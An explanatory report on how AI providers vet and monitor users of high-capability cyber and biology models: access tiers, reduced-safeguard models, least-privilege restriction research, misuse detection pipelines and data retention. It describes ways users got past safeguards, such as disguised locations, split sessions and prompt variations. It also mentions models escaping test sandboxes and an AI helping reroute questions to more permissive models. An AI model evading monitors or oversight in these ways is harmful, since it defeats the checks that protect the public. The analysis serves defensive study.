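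Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone in June 2026 because it couldn't reliably tell in real time which users were the foreign nationals covered by the government's directive, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Within days it had revised its privacy policy so that it could ask consumer-plan users for identification. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested that the company wanted to make the two models available again. The type of document would still matter, because a driver's licence, unlike a passport, usually doesn't state nationality.

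Affiliation is better evidence of purpose. Most people at a vaccine institute work on vaccines, and they have colleagues who might notice something odd and an employer who could dismiss them. But an institution can have harmful aims. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. A state could give the scientists in such a program real jobs and certificates and a plausible research topic.

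The biology users whom Anthropic cut off in 2026 show what each check might catch. Tom's Guide reports that one researcher reached Claude from an unsupported region through virtual infrastructure in the United States and an automatically generated account. An identity check might well have exposed that. Other requests came through a platform that served many life sciences researchers, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Checking their affiliations would have shown that they were real virologists, but not what they planned to do with the answers.

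In cybersecurity, a provider can also ask whether the user has permission. A signed agreement to test a bank's systems shows that a particular attack on a particular target is legitimate. It is better evidence of purpose than a job title, although the tester could still use the same model to attack somebody else. The nearest equivalent in biology would be an approved research protocol, but a question about viral proteins could belong to many protocols and doesn't identify a target.

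### Stolen accounts, cloud platforms and customers

All this evidence describes the person who applied, who may not be the person typing. An API key is especially easy to share because it is only a string of characters, and anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. Replacing keys every seven days limits how long a stolen one works. Anthropic requires customers in its two higher tiers to turn off API keys. It recommends a system in which a company's software proves its identity to get temporary credentials.

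Sharing within an organisation is harder to prevent. In the higher tiers, administrators may add only members of the team named in the application. But on Anthropic's Team plan, which is limited to Defense Access, approval covers every user, so a company that applies on behalf of two security engineers also gives access to everyone else on its plan.

When a business uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, its account is with the cloud company, so Anthropic can't assume the account belongs to the organisation it vetted. An administrator has to link the account to the organisation, typically by running a command that proves control of the account. Anthropic largely excludes customers of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. OpenAI offers Daybreak on Bedrock, but not GPT-Rosalind.

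An approved customer could also undo the vetting by building a product that lets unvetted people use the model. OpenAI therefore bans Daybreak customers from reselling access or building the model into services for outsiders, and directs companies with external products to a separate partner program. GPT-Rosalind's rules also limit its use to internal work by authorised staff.

Anthropic's separate approval for client work covers one service at a time. In a managed service, the security firm's staff use Claude, and the client receives only a finished report or repaired code. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, which would give unvetted people nearly the same access as the approved firm.

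### Researchers without the right institution

These rules exclude people who can't produce the required evidence, even if they are harmless. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist in Taiwan described paying for a personal account because the university had no budget for an institutional one. OpenAI blocked the virologist's questions and recommended a program that only organisations can join. An immunology PhD student in the United States had the same problem with a personal account that the department paid for. The researcher who started the thread argued that such limits add to existing inequalities for scientists in Brazil and other countries with less equipment and funding.

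OpenAI hasn't confirmed who these people are, and we can't tell from a complaints thread how common the problem is. But they describe the rules accurately. University labs outside the United States also can't use the Rosalind Academic Plan, which gives American university labs access without an Enterprise agreement.

OpenAI requires an institution because it wants to separate "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no legitimate scientific need. A lone researcher can prove their identity and training, but has no insider-risk program and no supervisor to report misuse. Independent researchers have long found and reported security flaws, which may be why both companies accept individuals in cybersecurity.

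The forum users proposed other evidence. The virologist suggested institutional ID cards, email addresses and websites. The PhD student wanted a yearly review of background checks, transcripts or grant numbers, publications and a questionnaire. A publication record would be hard to fake and could work in any country, but it would favour established scientists over students. The PhD student acknowledged that background checks would be easier for US citizens. None of this would replace an institution's oversight, so a provider might reasonably give individuals less access than it gives a laboratory, as Daybreak already does in cybersecurity.

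Wybitul foresaw that relying on certificates would shut out researchers in countries that don't issue them, and recommended that providers work with regional authorities and approve these researchers manually in the meantime. Manual approval would be slower and more expensive than an automated check, but a provider could reserve it for people who can't get certificates.

The companies have done more about cost. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers qualified applicants worldwide free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API for work such as disease surveillance and pandemic preparedness. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteer-run software projects with security. Neither offer helps someone like the virologist in Taiwan, whose question about acidity inside infected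 cells was basic research.

### Jurisdiction, military customers and the US government

An organisation can have all the right documents and still fail verification because of where it operates or whom it serves. In October 2026, Anthropic published the factors it considers for the Cyber Verification Program. They include the legal environment, the risk that someone will divert the capabilities to another use, and the risk that access "could be compelled". For example, a government might order a local security firm to hand over its account. The firm's honesty would not prevent this, so Anthropic has a reason to judge the country as well as the applicant. As a result, honest defenders in such countries, who may face the same government's hackers, have to manage without the tools.

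Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on or repurpose the capabilities. It doesn't ban them, and the current rules include a route for government red teams, which test their own side's defences. The company has since removed the list of factors from the program's help page, so new applicants know less about what might count against them.

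Anthropic works with the US government to review every organisation that applies for Specialized Access. The tier covers attacks on systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks, so a vetting mistake could endanger national security. Government agencies may also know things about an applicant that a company can't find out. But the arrangement gives the US a say over who may test infrastructure in other countries. A European grid operator that wanted this access would have to pass a review involving a foreign government, which might also learn where the operator suspected its defences were weak.

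The early admissions favoured American organisations and existing partners. All the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June were American, according to a company statement carried by MLex (2026). Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier program for selected partners, then moved into Specialized Access without new approval for current models. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad.

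For most applicants, the company alone decides whether to grant access. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to withdraw it at their sole discretion. An organisation that Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Reapplying may help a firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but not one that Anthropic rejected because of its country's laws.

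## What each access tier unlocks

After approving a user, a provider has to change the system that answers them. It can switch off or loosen the classifiers around a model, train another model that refuses less, or control how much of a model's knowledge or capability each user can use. OpenAI's Daybreak uses the first two methods, while Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relies mainly on the first. The third is still mostly research, though a provider can get a cruder version by putting a model inside a product that performs only one task.

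### Standard, Blue and Red

OpenAI applies its standard safeguards to everyone outside Daybreak. OpenAI says that on GPT-5.6 these are meant to make malicious use harder at scale while allowing the daily work of securing systems. Daybreak adds two tiers, Blue and Red. The table shows their terms in late November 2026, as OpenAI describes them.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
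| Models | General-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra | The same | The same, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval, and GPT-5.5-Cyber is only for existing users |
| Safeguards | Standard | Reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; standard on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | Reduced refusals on all of these |
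| Permitted work | Threat modelling, code review, patching, general defence | Also malware analysis, vulnerability triage, incident response, checking that patches work | Also penetration testing, red teaming, writing and validating exploits |

The newest models keep their standard safeguards under Blue. OpenAI hasn't explained this for every model, but GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's risk policy. OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, all without step-by-step guidance. A Blue customer who wants help with malware must therefore choose between Astra with standard safeguards and an older or weaker model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers, but they can't assume that an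 approval will cover the next model.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and the user then has to request it each time. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user switches on a toggle that is off by default. A developer using the API adds a setting that names the tier. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, API requests without this setting get standard safeguards, whereas on earlier models they got the highest tier available to the project. Choosing Red doesn't change the model, so a developer who wants GPT-5.6-Cyber has to name it as well.

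These switches reduce accidental exposure. A security engineer might test exploits in the morning and fix a web page in the afternoon, and the web page work doesn't need a permissive model. The switches do little against a thief who has taken over the engineer's account, because the thief can change them too.

### Why removing the outer filters changed so little

When OpenAI introduced the two tiers in August 2026, it tested how often its models completed requests for advanced cyber work. The requests included bypassing a login, gaining extra privileges on a computer, and building exploit chains, which combine several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results.

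| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

A request to GPT-5.6 Sol normally has to get past both the classifiers around the model and the model's own training. Blue removed the classifiers, but Sol still refused nearly everything in the test, completing 4 of every 200 requests without the classifiers and 3 with them. The classifiers thus seem to have stopped about a quarter of the requests Sol would otherwise have completed, but that was only 1 in every 200 requests tested.

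This doesn't make the classifiers redundant. They might stop a great deal if a jailbreak made Sol more compliant, or if OpenAI used them with GPT-5.6-Cyber, but OpenAI published no results for either case.

To get past the second barrier, OpenAI had to change the model. It built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol and trained it to refuse fewer high-risk dual-use requests and to perform better at specialised tasks such as finding unknown vulnerabilities. In one published example, the user asks for a Mac program that avoids the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber helps, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and Sol, with or without Blue, refuse. Thieves use such programs to take over accounts, and the request doesn't mention permission to test anything, so whether it is safe to answer depends on OpenAI having vetted the user properly.

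### What the completion test leaves out

The test is weak evidence of how useful Blue is, because OpenAI chose requests for advanced offensive work, and Blue is for tasks such as investigating a break-in or checking a patch. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates. Blue may have helped them considerably, but measuring that would require a sample of their ordinary requests.

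A completed request isn't necessarily a correct one, either. On other tests in the same announcement, GPT-5.6-Cyber had a mixed record against Sol:

- It was better at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits on a benchmark called ExploitGym.
- It was also better at finding new vulnerabilities in open-source software and judging their severity.
- It scored lower on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI blames on its sometimes shorter and less detailed reports.
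- It did worse on ExploitBench, a harder exploitation test, when each model had 300 turns. The gap narrowed at 600.

A penetration tester might therefore need GPT-5.6-Cyber to get any answer to one question and prefer Sol for the next.

More importantly, the test counts every completion as a success. That makes sense if every user is an authorised tester, but a model that helped every criminal would get the same score. The 95% figure doesn't measure how many attackers pass the vetting, or whether the model was right to decline the other 5% of requests. OpenAI also wrote the test, ran it on its own models, and didn't publish the full set of requests.

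There is better evidence that the model can do useful work. OpenAI's researchers used it to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Together, the flaws allowed an attacker to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. OpenAI reported both to Google, which fixed the one that OpenAI describes in detail. The company also says the model found more than 400 flaws in the kernel (the core program) of a popular operating system, each of which could give an attacker extra privileges. An attacker with a Red account could search for the same kinds of flaws and keep them secret.

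### Specialised models and their scope

The models that OpenAI reserves for Red aren't always its most capable. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical", while GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, reached "Critical". Anyone with ordinary access to Astra is therefore using a more dangerous model by this measure, but with stronger restrictions. So Red partly controls how readily a model helps, as well as how much it can do.

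GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, is more restricted. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because it might supercharge cyberattacks. An organisation needs approval for the model itself as well as for Red, and its API requests must come from internet addresses on an approved list.

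According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. This addresses a danger that vetting can't remove, which is that an honest tester's AI agent might move from a server the tester has permission to attack to one that belongs to somebody else. OpenAI had warned in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment (a model pursuing something its user didn't intend) as well as from misuse. It recommended running them in isolated environments and having an automated reviewer check risky actions before the agent takes them.

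Other companies restrict access to models in similar ways. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google offers Flash Cyber only to vetted defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power in the industry, because a security firm's competitiveness now depends partly on which models an AI company lets it use.

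### Anthropic's tiers use the same models

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, based on the kind of security work a team does. All three include the same models (Claude Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), but the safeguards differ by tier. The table follows Anthropic's current rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, malware analysis, incident response, vulnerability triage and validation | Penetration testing, imitating real attackers, building offensive tools and exploits | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
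| Intended users | Security teams, independent researchers, volunteer software maintainers | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Teams authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |

A power company that wants to find intruders on its network needs Defense Access. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify the company for Specialized Access, the top tier. Only people it has authorised to attack the grid's control systems, and whose work Red Team Access still blocks, would have a case for that tier.

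The user limits reduce the number of accounts that a thief could steal or an employee could misuse. In Anthropic's developer console, every organisation administrator counts towards the limit, so a company with 10 administrators has room for only 15 other people in Specialized Access. If the company exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

On most Anthropic products, an administrator assigns the program to a role or workspace, and everyone there gets reduced safeguards until the administrator changes the setting. This is more convenient than Daybreak's request-by-request control, but safeguards stay reduced even during work that doesn't require it. Anthropic recommends giving each tier its own workspace or role, which limits the problem if administrators follow the advice.

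Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted users. Comparing their scores therefore shows the effect of the safeguards alone. The safeguards make little difference outside restricted fields. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable. Its table of cybersecurity results includes scores for Mythos but not Fable, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards reduce the cybersecurity capability available to ordinary users.

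### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic developed these tiers in stages. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The separate Cyber Verification Program then offered a single level of reduced safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models.

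In October, Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 to the Cyber Verification Program, split the program into three tiers and opened all of them to applications. Glasswing members went into the highest tier, but the change was larger in the lowest tier, where an independent bug hunter with a paid personal plan could now apply to use Mythos 5.1 for defensive work.

Mythos 5.2 joined all three tiers in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that it was better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of isolated test environments. Anthropic includes new models in existing tiers from the start, whereas OpenAI has been keeping them out of Blue. Anthropic's approach gives approved defenders a better model sooner, but any mistake in the original vetting also carries over to that model.

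### Giving people the result without the model

A provider can also let people benefit from a powerful model without letting them prompt it directly. Since August, business customers have been able to use a Mythos model through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities. The customer selects the code to scan and receives a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. But the customer can't tell Mythos to write an exploit, and to work on a fix interactively, they have to use a model they already have access to. Anthropic argues that this is much safer than direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model.

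The output can still be dangerous, since a precise description of an unfixed flaw is useful to an attacker too. Anthropic intends the tool for code that the customer owns. This matters because a customer who scanned someone else's program could use the listed flaws to attack it.

Other security companies can build similar products with a provider's approval. Axios reports that OpenAI is allowing companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM to put Daybreak's models into security products and services. A hospital that would never apply for an access tier can then benefit from the models through a supplier.

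### What no tier unlocks

No Anthropic tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request in which the user states malicious intent. These limits apply even to Specialized Access. For example, a team testing a power grid may show that an attacker could open a circuit breaker but may not cause a blackout.

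OpenAI likewise keeps some safeguards on every Daybreak tier. Even Red customers may use it only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI wrote in August that Blue "removes those guardrails" (the outer filters around Sol), but its current help page says most existing safeguards still apply. The company may have tightened Blue's restrictions since then, or the filters may be only a small part of what it counts as safeguards.

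Approval in cybersecurity doesn't extend to other fields. A penetration tester with Specialized Access is still subject to Anthropic's ordinary biology safeguards, and a laboratory that wants help with both viruses and network security needs two approvals. This keeps a mistake in one vetting process from affecting the other.

Anthropic warns that permitted work can still be blocked by mistake in every tier. Customers approved for Daybreak still need a separate arrangement to stop OpenAI from keeping their data.

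### Least-privilege language models

An approved penetration tester probably doesn't need the model's knowledge of pathogens, but the model still has it, and an attacker might defeat the training and classifiers meant to keep users from getting it. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the model itself. The proposal applies the principle of least privilege from computer security, that a user or program should have only the access it needs for its task.

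One argument against output filters is that they give attackers too many chances. If each attempt has probability p of producing a forbidden answer, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, the chance is about 63% after a thousand attempts. Restricting what the model can compute might bring p close to zero.

The design has three parts. A monitor collects signals about a request, such as its text or the user's role. An allocator uses these signals to choose a privilege level, g. An enforcer then applies that level inside the model as the model computes its answer. The aim is to keep the average g as low as possible while still reaching a chosen level of performance.

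#### How the restriction works

A language model processes text by repeatedly multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of learned weights, called matrices. Rauba and colleagues replace some of these matrices with a sum of simple pieces. Each piece is a column b multiplied by a row a, and at privilege level g the model uses only the first g pieces:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each piece can change the result in only one direction, so if a matrix has 896 pieces and g is 56, the result can vary in at most 56 independent directions. Raising g to 57 keeps the same 56 pieces and adds another, so a higher level only adds to what the model can compute. The provider can change g from one request to the next without storing a second model.

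Cutting an ordinary model down in this way ruins it, because its training assumed that all the pieces would be present. The team therefore trained the models further. At each step, they measured the prediction error at the full level, L_full, and at one randomly chosen lower level, L_g, and minimised:

e^(−s_full) × L_full + s_full + e^(−s_g) × L_g + s_g

The model also learns s_full and s_g. Raising either one gives the corresponding error less weight but also adds to the total loss, which discourages training from ignoring either level. After this training, performance declined gradually as the team lowered g.

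#### What the experiments found

The team used three small open-weight models with 0.5 billion to about 1 billion parameters. In the first experiments, the models judged statements about strings of characters, such as whether one string contained another or whether every bracket had a partner. At low privilege, the models could still solve easy examples, but their accuracy on hard ones fell.

Rauba and colleagues then compared rules for choosing the level. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B on the substring task, averaged over three accuracy targets.

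| Rule | Average level used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the full level | 2,048 | 100% |
| Always use the lowest level | 128 | 76% |
| Use one level chosen in advance | 597 | 92% |
| Start low and rise step by step when unsure | 291 | 89% |
| Start low and jump to the full level when unsure | 859 | 90% |

The step-by-step rule used only about 14% of the full level, but it lost some accuracy and needed repeated passes through the model. It would be a poor rule for controlling dangerous knowledge because it raises privilege when the model is unsure of an answer, and a difficult question about modifying a virus could make a model unsure. A real access tier would need a maximum level based on verified facts about the user. The design allows for this, but in the experiments the allocator received only the prompt.

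Another experiment, closer to what a provider would need, tested models on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics while lowering the level in one part of a model at a time. Many of these cuts had no noticeable effect, but a few lowered accuracy in particular subjects. An automated search then tried combinations of up to nine cuts. It scored each combination by taking accuracy in the subjects to keep and subtracting twice the accuracy in the subjects to suppress, with a heavy penalty if accuracy in any subject to keep fell by more than one percentage point.

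The search found combinations that suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, with little damage elsewhere, so a single model can lose one subject and keep others. However, a model that had lost all of chemistry would be useless to a pharmacist. A provider would want to remove only the knowledge of nerve agents and leave the rest of chemistry intact, which is a much finer distinction.

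The team also checked whether lowering the level removes an ability or only hides it. They told Pythia-1B to ignore a question about brackets and write a poem about the moon, then used a linear probe to look for the correct answer in the model's activations. At levels of 512 and above, the probe could find the answer even though the model didn't give it. At 64 and below, the probe did about as well as guessing. Refusal therefore left the answer inside the model, but lowering the level far enough apparently removed it. The evidence comes from only one simple task, on which the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed at those low levels, and a more powerful probe might have found something the linear one missed.

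#### How far this is from use

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it uses this method in its access tiers. The tested models are tiny by current standards, and nobody in the study tried to jailbreak a restricted model or recover a suppressed subject by training it further. Rauba and colleagues write that repeated questions can't recover a suppressed ability, but elsewhere acknowledge that clever prompting or further training might. They don't consider the method a safety guarantee by itself.

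A developer can apply this method to an existing model, which is a practical advantage over the expert modules that Wybitul proposed. But the developer has to search for the parts of the model that hold the knowledge and hope that none of it remains elsewhere.

Users might also not notice the restriction, because a model at a low privilege level may give a worse answer instead of refusing. Fable 5 would have done this under the hidden limits that Anthropic abandoned in June. Rauba and colleagues warn that providers could use the technique for secret censorship or discriminatory access tiers, and recommend pairing it with transparency, monitoring and adversarial testing.

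## Watching accounts over time

A provider assigns an access tier based on what it knows about a user at approval. Later, a penetration tester's contract with a bank may end while the account stays open, or a scientist who passed every check may move to a secret project. Approved users face fewer blocks, so the provider relies more on monitoring what they do. Ordinary accounts need monitoring too, because a harmful project can consist entirely of requests that look harmless individually.

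### Misuse that no single message shows

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people. Its instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange exposed the fraud. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow asked for help with price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Each request was routine, but together they showed that the manager was trying to get around European export controls, probably for Russian government and defence customers.

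Some users deliberately split their work across sessions so that no single session reveals the goal. A group in Yemen developing guided missiles did this with its programming. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

A provider can combine weak evidence by looking at a whole account. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to somebody planning an attack, and that attackers are five times as likely as other users to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the odds to only about 5 in 100,000. Eight independent signals of the same strength would multiply the original odds by 5^8, or 390,625, raising the probability that the user is planning an attack to about 80%.

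But the signals are rarely independent. A virologist who studies how viruses escape immunity might produce all eight signals in an ordinary week. So in practice, this method flags people who work on dangerous subjects, most of whom have good reasons to do so.

Other signals depend less on the subject. Hundreds of slight variations on one prompt suggest somebody is trying to get past a safeguard. A sudden change in an account's location or type of work may mean someone has stolen the account. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

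### From automated scan to suspension

In its draft misuse guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests tiered detection, in which cheap automated methods scan for misuse and people then check what the scans find. This saves reviewers' time and protects privacy, since people read only a small part of the traffic. A provider can add a stronger automated review in between. Suppose that 100 of a provider's million accounts belong to people attempting serious misuse, and that each stage catches 90% of the misusers who reach it:

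1. A cheap scan checks every account for warning signs, such as repeated blocks, and flags 10,000 accounts, including 90 of the misusers.
2. A more capable model reads the recent history of those 10,000 accounts and passes on 300, including 81 misusers.
3. Human investigators spend an hour on each of the 300 and identify 73 misusers.
4. The provider restricts or suspends those 73 accounts and refers the most serious cases to the authorities.

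The investigators read the records of only 3 accounts in every 10,000, but 27 of the 100 misusers go undetected. Each extra stage reduces work and intrusion but adds another chance to miss a misuser. A real provider wouldn't know how many it had missed, so the institute recommends testing detection systems regularly, including with red teams. It also advises developers to decide in advance who will handle an incident, consider running drills, and share verified reports of misuse with other developers.

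A provider can limit an account without closing it. Anthropic can narrow the access it grants through its Cyber Verification Program instead of withdrawing it. Narrower access might suit a security firm whose staff went beyond the approved work by mistake. Losing access harms a verified firm more than an anonymous user, because the firm's approval may have taken weeks to get, while the anonymous user may only need a new email address. A mistaken withdrawal could also leave the firm unable to finish work for its clients.

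In March 2026, NIST returned to the subject with *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers. The paper divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. It puts misuse under security and violations of a provider's terms of service under compliance.

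Workshop participants said the field lacks trusted standards, and that organisations often don't know what to monitor or what to do when they find an anomaly. They said many organisations weren't looking for certain violations of their terms, such as the use of altered models to produce child sexual abuse material. Rao and colleagues also cite warnings that human reviewers may not keep up as systems grow. They cite research that found little public information about whether developers explain their enforcement decisions or allow appeals. The report collects opinions and published findings but doesn't test any monitoring system, so it doesn't show how much misuse tiered detection would catch.

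### The biology accounts that Anthropic closed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of five cases of possible bioweapons research. It had found several of them, and begun banning accounts, in May.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affected how it spreads and escapes immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Investigators linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform hid its customers' questions by using a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no copy of prompts or answers.

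Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and shared its findings with affected AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had presented as a way to reduce over-refusal.

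The classifiers had mixed success in the other four cases:

- A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Blocks on stronger models confined the work to two weak ones, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help.
- A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal focused on weakening a virus.
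- Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely without interruption. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and this research involved new compounds. One of the two asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and they might not know the final purpose of their research. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons program that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm, so outsiders can't check its suspicions.

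Anthropic could ban the users in the venom and toxin cases without determining their intent. Its stated reason was that they had broken its rules on where people may use Claude. If a scientist in a supported country had done the same research, Anthropic would have faced a much harder decision. It might face many such decisions. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses.

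Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through trusted access programs, supported by data retention. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also called for limiting such tools to trusted researchers. The cases are better evidence for monitoring than for vetting alone, because at least some of the users were real scientists at credible institutions. Anthropic also had an interest in publishing the cases, because they support a retention policy that many of its business customers had found difficult to accept.

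### The privacy cost of keeping records

A provider can connect requests over time only if it keeps some record of them. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its Fable and Mythos models took effect on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule mainly affected organisations with zero-retention agreements, because the company was already keeping consumers' conversations.

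By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations stored under this rule. If an automated system flags one, one of a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a tamper-proof log records the access. Anthropic deletes each conversation after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

These rules limit what employees can see, but a hacker could still steal the records, and a court could demand them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* calls safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts". Law firms and banks may also have legal duties to restrict who sees their clients' information, even if the AI company is trustworthy.

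The 30-day limit reduces this exposure of legitimate users' work but also makes slow projects harder to detect. An attacker who asked one question every five weeks would never have two in the records at once, unless a system had flagged an earlier one.

Anthropic requires data retention in its Cyber Verification Program to detect misuse by approved users. It makes an exception for organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos. These customers can have both reduced safeguards and zero retention, at least until a replacement system is available. For them, Anthropic has to rely heavily on its original vetting and checks of individual requests.

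By default, OpenAI keeps API monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, and approval for Daybreak doesn't change this default. OpenAI says that Daybreak customers with zero retention must also set up Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber. This system finds patterns of misuse without letting OpenAI's staff read the content.

### Leaving the records with the customer

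OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which the customer keeps its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls and automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find possible misuse, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that appeals can choose to share the underlying content. OpenAI began rolling out the system on September 22, 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

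Anthropic's version is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

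The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds the content | What the provider's staff can read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard retention | Anthropic or a cloud partner | Flagged content, through approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | Nothing, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The category and severity of an alert |
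| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted form | Nothing, unless the law requires human review |

OpenAI makes one exception to zero retention that applies to everyone. If its systems flag an image as possible child sexual abuse material, it keeps the image for human review, because the law requires it to report such material.

Customer-held records work well when the customer is honest and the threat is a rogue employee or a stolen key. A bank's security team can compare an alert with its staff records, which an AI company can't see. But if the customer is the attacker, the alert warns the people who should be investigated. The covert platform in the chikungunya case would have had good reason to ignore a flag about its own users. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what would happen if a customer ignored a serious flag.

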